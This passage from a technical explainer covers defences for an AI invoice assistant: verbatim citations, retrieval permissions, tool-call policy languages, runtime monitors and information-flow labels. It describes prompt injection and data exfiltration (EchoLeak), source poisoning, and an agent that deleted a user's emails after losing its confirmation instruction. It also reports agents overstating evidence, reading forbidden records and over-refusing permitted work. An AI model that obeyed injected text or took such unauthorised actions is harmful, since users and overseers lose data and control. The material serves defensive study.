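The host can instead produce the quotation. Willison credits Matt Yeung with an early version of this idea, called Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies the quotations from the source so that the model cannot alter them. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a ready-made version. The software first divides each document into sentences. While answering, the model marks the sentences it relies on in a fixed format, and the software converts each mark into a position in the document and a copy of the text there. Slightly shortened, a citation of the supply contract might look like this:

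```json
{
  "cited_text": "Payment is due 30 days after the buyer receives the invoice.",
  "document_title": "Supply contract, Harrow Paper",
  "start_char_index": 8412,
  "end_char_index": 8472
}
```

Write d for the stored text, q for the quotation, and a and b for the two positions. The quotation is verbatim if

d[a : b] = q,

where d[a : b] is the text from character a up to, but not including, character b. Any program can test this. If the host copied the quotation itself, the equation holds automatically, for the same reason that the assistant can't enter a wrong bank account in `propose_payment`: the model doesn't write that part.

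In the May 2026 version of its page, Anthropic states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee covers the citations that appear, but a statement may have none. In the November version, Anthropic tells programmers who extract data to check that every value has a citation, because it doesn't guarantee that. A contract that exists only as a scanned image can't be cited, because a citation must point to text. If the host supplies the contract's date in a separate field, the model can read the date but can't cite it. A citation is useful later only if the host keeps the exact text that the model received.

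OpenAI also returns positions with its web citations, but these mark the part of the answer that relies on a page. The reader still has to find the supporting passage on that page.

### Checking a payment term

Suppose the contract contains two clauses on payment:

> 7.1 Payment is due 30 days after the buyer receives the invoice.
>
> 7.2 For invoices under €2,000, payment is due after 14 days.

The assistant tells the bookkeeper that the March invoice, for €1,240, is due after 30 days, and cites clause 7.1. A checker then has to answer three separate questions.

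| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited document exist? | look it up among the stored documents | yes |
| Is the quotation verbatim? | compare it with the stored text, character by character | yes |
| Does the passage support the claim? | a person or another model reads both | no, because clause 7.2 applies |

The first two tests are exact, and the host can run them on every citation with very little computation. The third requires judgement, and its result depends on how much the checker reads. A checker that received only clause 7.1 would probably accept the claim.

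Suppose the assistant corrects itself, answers "14 days" and cites clause 7.2. The new citation passes all three tests, but the answer may still be wrong. The attachment may be an unsigned draft, or Harrow Paper may have agreed to 45 days in a later email. Rereading clause 7.2 would not reveal such an email, so someone has to search the mailbox again for evidence against the answer.

### How often the source supports the claim

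In tests of AI research tools, the cited page usually exists but often doesn't support the claim. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write reports with links, using 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. A program paired each sentence with its link and fetched the page. Another model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and supported its facts. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of these judgements by hand to calibrate the judge.

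| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Two strict scoring rules probably lowered the figures in the last column. A citation failed if the judge was uncertain, and a link at the end of a passage counted as the source for all the preceding sentences without links, even if it was meant only for the last one.

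Other tests give different numbers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and research agents and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. On another 2025 benchmark, reported in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78% and Claude with search 94%. The tests used different questions and scoring rules, so the range is weak evidence of which tool is best. Even so, a working link to a relevant page does not guarantee that the page confirms the sentence citing it.

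It's unclear whether more reading would help. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), by contrast, a small model's share rose from 45% to 58% when it received more of each source's text. These results may be compatible, because extra calls give the model more documents to mix up, while longer excerpts show it more of each document.

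A cited claim can also mislead by leaving out contrary evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim smoothed if some of the cited evidence supports it but the claim is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For each main claim in a report, one model collected supporting passages from all the cited documents, and another collected passages that limited or contradicted the claim. A judge model then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers tested seven systems. On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's claims scored 3 or above, and for Gemini Deep Research 85–93% did.

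Part of the explanation may be that the models opened few of the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna relied mostly on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. The researchers therefore had both models write their reports again, sometimes with the full text of the cited documents in the conversation, and sometimes with instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence.

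| What the model received | Luna: claims at 3 or above | Sonnet 5: claims at 3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| web search only | 29% | 61% |
| web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| full documents | 23% | 51% |
| full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each measure helped somewhat on its own, and together they removed more than half of the smoothed claims. A firm could apply both in its host without changing the model. The absolute percentages are less certain than the comparison. When a person independently scored 73 claims, the judge's score was within one point of the person's on 93% of them, but the person agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or above.

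### Documents written to be found

A source can be false even when the citation quotes it verbatim and the passage fully supports the claim. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied how easily an ordinary person can get a text into the answers of AI search platforms. They collected 17,211 citations from ten platforms. On the platform where citations were most concentrated, 20 sites accounted for 70.8% of them. They then tested 22 publishing sites connected with frequently cited sources, and on 15 of these a new user could open an account and post with little or moderate difficulty.

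When Liu and colleagues published articles about a concept they had invented, eight of the ten platforms cited the articles within seven days. The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to promote another invented topic. This produced 13 posts, and one platform cited the material within an hour. That single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often. An invented concept is also the easiest case, because no genuine pages compete with the false ones. The researchers do not claim that this method can reliably change answers on arbitrary subjects.

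Strangers can also send mail to the accounts mailbox, so a thief could send a false amendment to the supply contract. `search_mail` might rank it above the real contract because it matches the query more closely. The amendment need not contain instructions to the model, so software that looks for prompt injection would have nothing to detect. The host would copy the quotation correctly, and the answer would pass all three tests.

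Restricting the collection is a more promising defence. If the firm keeps signed contracts in a folder that only its staff can add to, the host can answer questions about payment terms from that folder alone. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts a list of permitted sites for a similar purpose. The list gives little protection if it includes sites where anyone can post.

### When the assistant can read more than its user

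Retrieval can also return a genuine document that the person asking has no right to see. *Securing the Agent* (2026) points out that search software ranks documents by relevance, not permission, so when several customers share a system, one customer's query can return another's confidential data. Suppose the firm lets warehouse staff ask the assistant about deliveries, and the accounts mailbox also contains letters about wages. If a worker asks why costs rose in March, the best match may be a letter about a colleague's pay. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, since the host uses its own read permission on behalf of someone who lacks it.

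One approach is to rely on the model to work out what the person may see. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested this with 100 simulated office tasks, each in two versions. The request was the same in both, but company records made it permissible in only one. In one task, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy requires someone to verify the recipient before anybody opens the confidential bank record. Some agents requested the policy and the bank record at the same time, found that verification had failed, and correctly refused to pay, but they had already read the record. A model passed a task only if it did no harm in the forbidden version and completed the work in the permitted one.

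GPT 6.2 Astra passed 59.8% of the tasks, the most of the 11 model configurations, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. Gemini completed 91.7% of the permitted work and never carried out a forbidden action, but it read protected records too early in 34.3% of the forbidden cases. GPT rarely read records too early but refused or put off 31.8% of the permitted requests. Across all the models, reading records too early accounted for 78.3% of the violations. The researchers deliberately kept difficult tasks, so these rates do not estimate how often violations occur in real offices.

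On a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, the researchers gave four models a short list of checks to make, without the results of those checks. The models' success rates, which had ranged from 31% to 86%, rose to 100% or nearly 100%. The models could apply the rules but often did not do so before reading unless prompted. A checklist is therefore useful, but only if someone has anticipated the right checks and the model follows it.

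In these tests, the simulated systems carried out every request the agents made. A host can instead refuse a request, but it has to do so before the text enters the conversation. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that permission rules can hardly control what the model writes after that. If the host used the access rights of the person asking instead of its own, the warehouse worker would not see the wage letter.

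Those rights may still be too wide if the answer goes to somebody else. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a paper from Microsoft, propose that everyone involved in an exchange must have permission to read whatever the host retrieves for it. If P is the set of participants and R(u) the set of documents that person u may read, the host may retrieve only from

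∩ R(u), taken over all u in P.

When the assistant drafts a reply to Harrow Paper, the participants are the bookkeeper and Harrow Paper. The bookkeeper may read every supplier's prices, but Harrow Paper may not, so the host leaves other suppliers' prices out of the search. The model can't reveal documents it never received, whatever instructions it follows. This works only if the permission lists are correct, every route to the documents applies them, and the host knows who the participants are, which the sales manager's name on an email doesn't prove.

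### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a user's work emails, files and chats. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee a prompt injection. If Copilot later retrieved that email while working for the employee, the text could cause it to send internal data to the outsider. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in a Spanish public database of software vulnerabilities, is dated 11 June and rates the flaw as critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

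Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Customers did not have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in practice.

Copilot is designed to follow strict permission rules, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. But a check of the employee's rights would have allowed every retrieval, because the employee was entitled to read the internal data. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) attributes the danger to the "lethal trifecta" of private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data out, and counts about a dozen earlier products vulnerable to this type of attack.

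Providers can restrict fetch tools to make data leaks less likely. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, because a model could otherwise put private data into an address and send it to whoever runs the site. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and suggests limiting the tool to known sites or switching it off.

The rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose would apply earlier, at retrieval. If the host counted the sender of every retrieved email as a participant, a stranger's message and the company's internal files could not enter the same conversation. But applying the rule that strictly would also stop the invoice assistant from comparing an unverified email with the supplier register, which is a large part of its job.

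## Rules that decide which calls go through

The firm needs to limit what the assistant does as well as what it reads. It can add an instruction to the conversation, such as "never draft a payment above €5,000", which the model will usually follow. Or it can program the limit into the host, which then blocks any larger payment regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, relied on an instruction to make OpenClaw, an agent that ran commands on her own computer, confirm before acting on her email inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the long task filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and that the software then compressed the conversation and lost the instruction. Screenshots that Willison describes show the agent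 running a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep, while Yue asked what it was doing. She could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later wrote that it had violated the instruction and that Yue was right to be upset.

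The instruction existed only as text in the conversation, so it disappeared when that text did. Some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe the same failure. If the host had held back every deletion until Yue confirmed it, the protection would not have depended on the model's memory. The host would have needed a separate operation for deleting emails, though, because filters on typed commands are unreliable.

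### A policy for the invoice assistant

The simplest policy lists the operations that may run. The firm would list the assistant's six operations, and the host would refuse everything else, including a new tool that appeared on an outside server. But the list doesn't limit amounts, so it would allow a draft payment of €500,000.

The second stage therefore limits the arguments. The supplier must be in the register, and the amount must not exceed €5,000. The host takes the bank account from the register, so the first condition also restricts payments to registered accounts. A similar condition on `send_reply` prevents the assistant from writing to strangers.

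Three payments of €4,000 satisfy these conditions, yet together they come to €12,000. If the firm wants to draft at most €10,000 a day, the monitor has to remember what it has already allowed. The whole policy is now

```
allow   search_mail, read_message, look_up_supplier
allow   propose_supplier_change
allow   send_reply       if the sender is in the register
allow   propose_payment  if the supplier is in the register
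                         and 0 < amount <= 5000
forbid  propose_payment  if total_today + amount > 10000
```

and the monitor applies it to each call as follows:

```
decide(call):
    if any forbid rule matches:  refuse
    if any allow rule matches:   run, and update total_today
    otherwise:                   refuse
```

The first two drafts of €4,000 go through and bring the total to €8,000. The third would bring it to €12,000, so the forbid rule matches and the host refuses it. Because of the last line, a forgotten allow rule blocks legitimate work, which somebody will soon notice. A forgotten forbid rule is more dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong.

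### Cedar, Dogwood and Aegis

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, developed an open-source language called Cedar for rules like these. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service that checks each tool call against Cedar rules at a gateway between agent and tools. In whole euros, the limit on a single payment would be

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"propose_payment",
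  resource
)
when { context.input.amount_eur <= 5000 };
```

`principal` stands for whoever makes the request, and here the rule applies to everyone. Like the short algorithm above, Cedar lets a forbid rule override a permit rule and denies any call that matches no rule.

Cedar has no loops and no memory, which keeps decisions fast and lets another program check all possible requests instead of testing a few. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose agent may grant bulk discounts, except on limited editions. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. The analysis program reports that the new policy is more permissive. It also finds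 conditions that can never hold, such as one that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member.

But Cedar cannot express the daily limit, because it has no memory of earlier calls. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules that count or add up earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an easy mistake in writing these rules, which is to add up completed transfers instead of requested ones. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same moment under a cap of $5,000, none has completed yet, so the rule allows all three. It would refuse the third if it added up requested transfers.

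Counting requests has a disadvantage too, because refused requests add to the total. After the assistant's third draft of €4,000, the total would be €12,000, and the monitor would refuse even a draft for €100 until the earlier requests left the time window. A host can avoid both problems by deciding on one request at a time and adding only accepted amounts to the total.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood's memory covers a single session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. The total would restart from zero in a second conversation on the same day, so the firm's assistant could draft €20,000 across two conversations. To enforce a daily limit, the firm would have to keep the total in its own database. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on rules with memory, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

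These rules refer to named fields, so they are of limited use for a tool that accepts any database query. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) instead describes software that extracts every piece of text from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks. The software then applies the customer's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In the researchers' test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the model takes a second or more to respond.

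The perfect score on 48 attacks is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Yuan and colleagues assembled the attacks themselves from documented techniques, and nearly all belong to categories that the patterns cover. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, the score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. The false positives may not be typical either. All six were legitimate database queries with "or" in a condition, so an agent that writes many such queries would trigger more. The patterns also would not flag a request to change Harrow Paper's bank account, because a thief's account number looks like any other.

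### Who writes the rules

AWS expects security, compliance and operations teams to write the rules, separately from the programmers who build the agent. A small firm has no such teams, and its bookkeeper is unlikely to know Cedar. AWS therefore offers a model that translates written English into rules. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service splits a document into individual requirements, sets aside those that the rule language cannot express, and translates the rest. A compiler rejects any rule that has faulty syntax or refers to a nonexistent tool, and the model tries again.

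The compiler cannot check whether a rule matches what its author meant. If the bookkeeper writes "no more than €10,000 a day", it is unclear whether a day is a calendar day or the past 24 hours, whether rejected drafts count, and whether the limit applies to each supplier or all of them together. Several of these readings would produce a valid rule, and only someone at the firm knows which is right. AWS returns each rule alongside the original sentence so that a person can compare them. A requirement such as acting in the customer's best interest cannot become a rule, because it contains no condition on any particular call.

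*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having a model write a new policy for each task. If the bookkeeper only wants a summary of this week's invoices, the policy might allow just the three operations that read data. A prompt injection in an invoice then could not lead to a draft payment, even though the firm generally allows such drafts. Like the assistant's rules, Progent's allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. Each rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the host ends the run, asks the user or sends the model an explanation. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before any stranger's text can influence it.

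Sometimes the request does not show what the task will need. A user may ask the agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, for instance, and only the email reveals that this involves posting a message. The model therefore proposes a new policy as it learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The host accepts the new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

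which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks this for every possible argument. All other updates need approval. A prompt injection may mislead the model that writes the policies, but it cannot widen the agent's permissions unless somebody, or some automatic setting, approves the change.

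Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers have planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

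In these tests, the host automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o, which wrote the policies, resisted the attacks, not the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to check.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. It also warns that an update may loosen the limits after a malicious tool result. The solver would detect this, but a careless reviewer could still approve it. No such policy can stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. If Harrow Paper inflated its invoice from €1,240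 to €4,900, the draft would satisfy every rule the firm has written.

### What a monitor can enforce

All these rules concern calls that the model has already made or is making now. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it cannot enforce any other kind of rule.

Treat a run of the assistant as a sequence of calls, which may go on forever. A property P is a set of runs, namely those that comply with some requirement. It is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can repair the run:

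if σ ∉ P, then some finite beginning τ of σ has no continuation in P.

The daily limit is an example. Once a third draft of €4,000 has gone through, no later call can undo the violation.

Suppose a monitor halts exactly those runs that break P. When it halts a run, it has seen only a finite beginning τ, including the call that the program is about to make. It would halt every run that begins with τ at the same point, because it would have seen the same calls. The monitor never halts a run that complies with P, so no run that begins with τ complies. P is therefore a safety property.

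A monitor can't enforce every safety property, because it may lack the facts it needs. For example, a rule against paying for goods that never arrived is a safety property, but the assistant's monitor can't enforce it without a record of deliveries, which it doesn't have.

The firm might also want every genuine invoice to lead to a draft payment eventually, which computer scientists call a liveness property. No finite record can show that this requirement has been violated, because the assistant could still write the draft later. A deadline of Friday evening would make failures visible, but halting the assistant then would not produce the missing draft. Dogwood cannot yet express requirements of this kind, though according to InfoQ, AWS plans to add them.

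Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors in *Edit Automata* (2005). These can suppress an action and let the run continue, or insert an action that the program did not take. Many hosts already suppress actions when they refuse a call and send the model an explanation. A monitor that can both suppress and insert actions can hold an action back and release it later, so it can enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

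Suppose every email that promises a payment must have a matching draft, before or after the email, and the model writes the email first. A monitor that can only halt the run must either let the email out, which breaks the rule if the draft never follows, or halt the run, which is a mistake if the draft would have followed. An editing monitor can hold the email until the model requests the draft and then let both through, so the email is never sent if the draft never comes.

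This works for an email because the model can continue without its result. It would not work for a search, since the model needs the text it returns to decide what to do next. It is often simpler to replace the requirement with a stricter safety rule, in this case that the draft must come first. The monitor then refuses an email sent before the draft, and the model can make the two calls in the right order.

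Insertion could also help with forgotten invoices, since the host itself could put every invoice without a draft into the bookkeeper's queue at five o'clock. Not all existing products have these powers. AWS says its policy engine can permit or deny a call but not change it, so removing a social security number from a note requires a separate tool. Errico's (2026) specification for monitors, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, lists five possible decisions: allow, deny, modify, defer, and ask for further authorisation.

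### Checking a plan before it runs

Schneider's monitor cannot enforce liveness because it sees only the past. If the model writes out its whole plan in advance, software can examine every path the plan might take. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, do this for CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which a model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside text. A simplified plan for Harrow Paper's invoice might be

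```python
invoice = read_message("Harrow Paper, March")
supplier = look_up_supplier("Harrow Paper")
if invoice.account == supplier.account:
    propose_payment("Harrow Paper", invoice.number, invoice.amount)
```

The firm requires that every invoice the assistant reads leads to an entry in the bookkeeper's queue. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, this is

AG( read_message ⇒ AF( propose_payment ∨ propose_supplier_change ) ).

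AG means "at every point on every path", AF means "now or later, on every path", and ∨ means "or". CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states, with a transition for each possible next step. A program called a model checker then searches all paths through these states for one that breaks the requirement. Here it finds the path on which the two account numbers differ and the plan ends without an entry. Before the assistant opens any email, CaMeLoT describes this path to the model, which might repair the plan by adding a step that drafts a supplier change for the bookkeeper to check.

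Nikolaou and colleagues tested the method on plans for a computer security team. They wrote seven rules and a faulty plan for each, such as one that opens an incident ticket and never resolves it or passes it on. CaMeLoT caught all seven faults, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result mainly illustrates the difference between the two systems. They also ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. In 22 of these, the plan did not do what the user wanted. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75.

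CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request. The model chooses among ten fixed forms, such as "B is allowed only after A", and ordinary code turns the choice into a formula. When models wrote the formulas directly, GPT-4.1 nano's were all valid on 12 of the 97 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 96. GPT-4.1 nano often used names that did not exist. A valid formula can still state the wrong requirement, as with AWS's translated rules. With the fixed forms, all of Haiku's formulas were valid, but they required exactly the right actions on only 85 tasks.

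The check also can't use facts that appear only during the run, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeL therefore still has to check each call, and if it refuses the payment, the draft that the plan called for never appears. CaMeLoT doesn't work out which way conditions and loops will go, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan because of a path that could never occur. It also needs a complete plan, so it can't check an agent that chooses each call after seeing the last result.

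### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose the firm buys paper from two suppliers and does not want one supplier's prices to influence what it writes to the other. The assistant emails Harrow Paper and asks for a 3% discount. The record of this run does not show whether the other supplier's lower price prompted the request. To find out, someone would have to change that price, repeat the run and compare the emails.

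Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements of this kind hyperproperties, in a 2010 paper of that name. A property is a set of runs, so each run complies or fails by itself. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so whether a system complies depends on all its possible runs together. In the example, any two runs σ and σ′ must satisfy

inputs(σ) = inputs(σ′) ⇒ emails(σ) = emails(σ′),

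where "inputs" leaves out the competitor's prices and "emails" means those to Harrow Paper. A model that picks its words partly at random may write different emails from identical inputs. For such a model, the requirement has to compare the probabilities of the emails instead.

A monitor that checks one run at a time cannot enforce exactly this, but it can enforce a stricter rule that the assistant may not email Harrow Paper once it has read a competitor's prices in the same conversation. That rule is a safety property, because the first forbidden email violates it. It would also block a reply that only confirms a delivery date, unless the host can track which data went into which email.

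## Tracking where data came from before acting on it

A host that tracked where its data came from could let the assistant confirm a delivery date to Harrow Paper and still keep a competitor's prices out of the email. It could also distinguish a new supplier account number that the bookkeeper checked by phone and typed in from one that the model copied out of a stranger's email. The two calls look the same, so a rule about the call alone can't allow one and refuse the other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, makes the general point that harm can come from what influenced an action as well as from its content.

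### Keeping strangers' text away from the plan

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can give reliable safety guarantees. They recommend restricting agents so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. Their paper describes six designs that do this to varying degrees.

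The simplest approach is a fixed menu, where the model translates a request into one of several prepared actions and never receives the results. A customer service chatbot, for example, might offer a link to the last order or directions to the password settings. Tool results can't mislead this model, but it also can't do any task that depends on them.

Another design has the model write its list of calls before it reads anything. Asked to send today's schedule to the boss, the model plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email contains. This is a serious gap for the invoice assistant, because if it plans to read Harrow Paper's message and draft the change it asks for, the draft will contain the thief's account number.

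Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, published in 2023, is a stricter design that uses two models. A planning model chooses the tool calls without seeing any untrusted text, which goes only to an isolated model that has no tools. The host stores the isolated model's answers under names such as `$VAR`, and the planning model can pass a name to a tool without seeing the answer itself. CaMeL also works this way, with the plan written as a program.

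In a variant for large numbers of files, the host starts one isolated model per file. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Each isolated model may return only yes or no to whether its file is an invoice, and another model then emails the files that passed. An attacker can write a malicious file that gets counted as an invoice, but a fake invoice would have achieved the same result.

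All these designs protect the choice of tool calls better than the values passed in those calls. To protect the values, the host has to know where each one came from.

### Labels and how they combine

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, attaches two labels to everything an agent handles. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality label is L (low) for public or H (high) for secret. This method, called information-flow control, goes back to a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

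The labels have an order, written ⊑, which gives the direction in which data may flow: T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. Trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable, but not the reverse. When the host combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at or above both:

- T ⊔ U = U
- L ⊔ H = H
- (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

The last line covers a text that draws on the supplier register, which is trusted but secret, and a stranger's public web page. The text is untrusted because of the web page and secret because of the register. A set of labels with an order and joins like this is a lattice (strictly, a join-semilattice).

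A confidentiality label can also be the set of people who may read something. The join of two labels is then the intersection of the sets. If the bookkeeper, the owner and Harrow Paper may read a contract, but only the bookkeeper and the owner may read a price list, then only those two may read a summary of both. The rule Bhatt and colleagues propose applies such permissions when the host retrieves documents. Labels also apply them to whatever the model writes using those documents.

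The host cannot observe which parts of a conversation influenced the model's output. *Kairos* calls the tracking of single values through a model an open problem. FIDES therefore assumes the worst and gives the output the join of the labels of everything the model received. Slightly simplified, the algorithm is

```
context = label of the user's request
repeat:
    output = model(conversation)          # gets the label context
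    if output is an answer: finish
    if the call's labels break the policy: refuse it
    result = run the call
    label(result) = label(call) ⊔ labels of its arguments
                    ⊔ labels of the stored data the tool read
    add result to the conversation
    context = context ⊔ label(result)
```

Data that a tool writes gets the same label as the tool's result, so storing a stranger's text and reading it back does not make the text trusted.

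Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential call (one that could do damage) may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient may read that data. The second policy alone doesn't stop a prompt injection from triggering an email, but it limits what the email can reveal. If the assistant tries to reply to the message about the new account and include Harrow Paper's current bank details, the host blocks the email, because only the firm's staff may read the register and the sender is not one of them.

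The drawback of using the algorithm this way is that once the assistant opens a single email, the context becomes untrusted and every consequential call after that fails.

FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data from the model. If a result would raise the label of the context, the host stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The host does this field by field, so the model might see an email's date but only a variable in place of the body. The context stays trusted, and the model can still pass the variable to a tool. The host then fills in the value along with its label. A policy can set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting untrusted text in its body.

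If the model needs to know what a variable contains before it can continue, it can open the variable, which taints the context, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. Constrained decoding can limit that answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. With n options, whoever wrote the variable's contents can influence the answer by at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for yes or no and three for eight options. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, so a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. The label doesn't include the number of answers, so a long enough series of yes-or-no questions could still reveal an account number.

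### The bank-account email, label by label

Suppose the firm now lets the assistant draft a change of account only if the account number is trusted. An untrusted yes-or-no answer may influence whether the assistant writes the draft. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to deal with today's message from Harrow Paper. The table leaves out confidentiality, and "U (yes/no)" means that the only untrusted content is a yes-or-no answer.

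| Step | New data | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bookkeeper types the request | T | T |
| 2. The model requests `read_message`, which the policy always allows | T | T |
| 3. The host stores the email's text in the variable `email` | U | T |
| 4. An isolated model reads `email` and answers that it does ask for a new account; the planning model sees the answer | U (yes/no) | U (yes/no) |
| 5. The isolated model extracts the account number, and the host stores it in `account` | U (text) | U (yes/no) |
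| 6. The planning model requests `propose_supplier_change` with `account` | refused | U (yes/no) |

At step 6, the host checks two labels. The decision to make the call depends on an untrusted yes or no, which the policy allows, but the new account number is untrusted text, which it does not allow. The host refuses the call because of where the number came from, whether or not the email contains hidden instructions.

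The host can now ask the bookkeeper to endorse the account number, which means raising its label from untrusted to trusted. The bookkeeper calls Harrow Paper on the phone number in the register, and the sales manager confirms the new account.

| Step | New data | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 7. The bookkeeper endorses `account`, and the host changes its label | T | U (yes/no) |
| 8. The planning model repeats the request | allowed | U (yes/no) |

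The host stores the draft, which waits for approval like any other. If the sales manager had not known about the change, the bookkeeper would have refused to endorse the number, and the thief's draft would not have reached the queue.

If the bookkeeper endorsed the whole email, any instructions hidden in it would also become trusted. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, ties each confirmation to one exact value and one exact tool, so approving an account number for the register would not also approve it for a payment tool. It deliberately does not limit how an agent combines values that a person has endorsed separately. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly lets a person release one exact piece of secret content for one operation before a deadline. The data keeps its label, so the next release needs a new decision.

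### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the Progent and CaMeLoT results, also includes tasks in the chat program Slack. It pairs each ordinary task with every attacker goal in the same environment (about 35 in all), then checks whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

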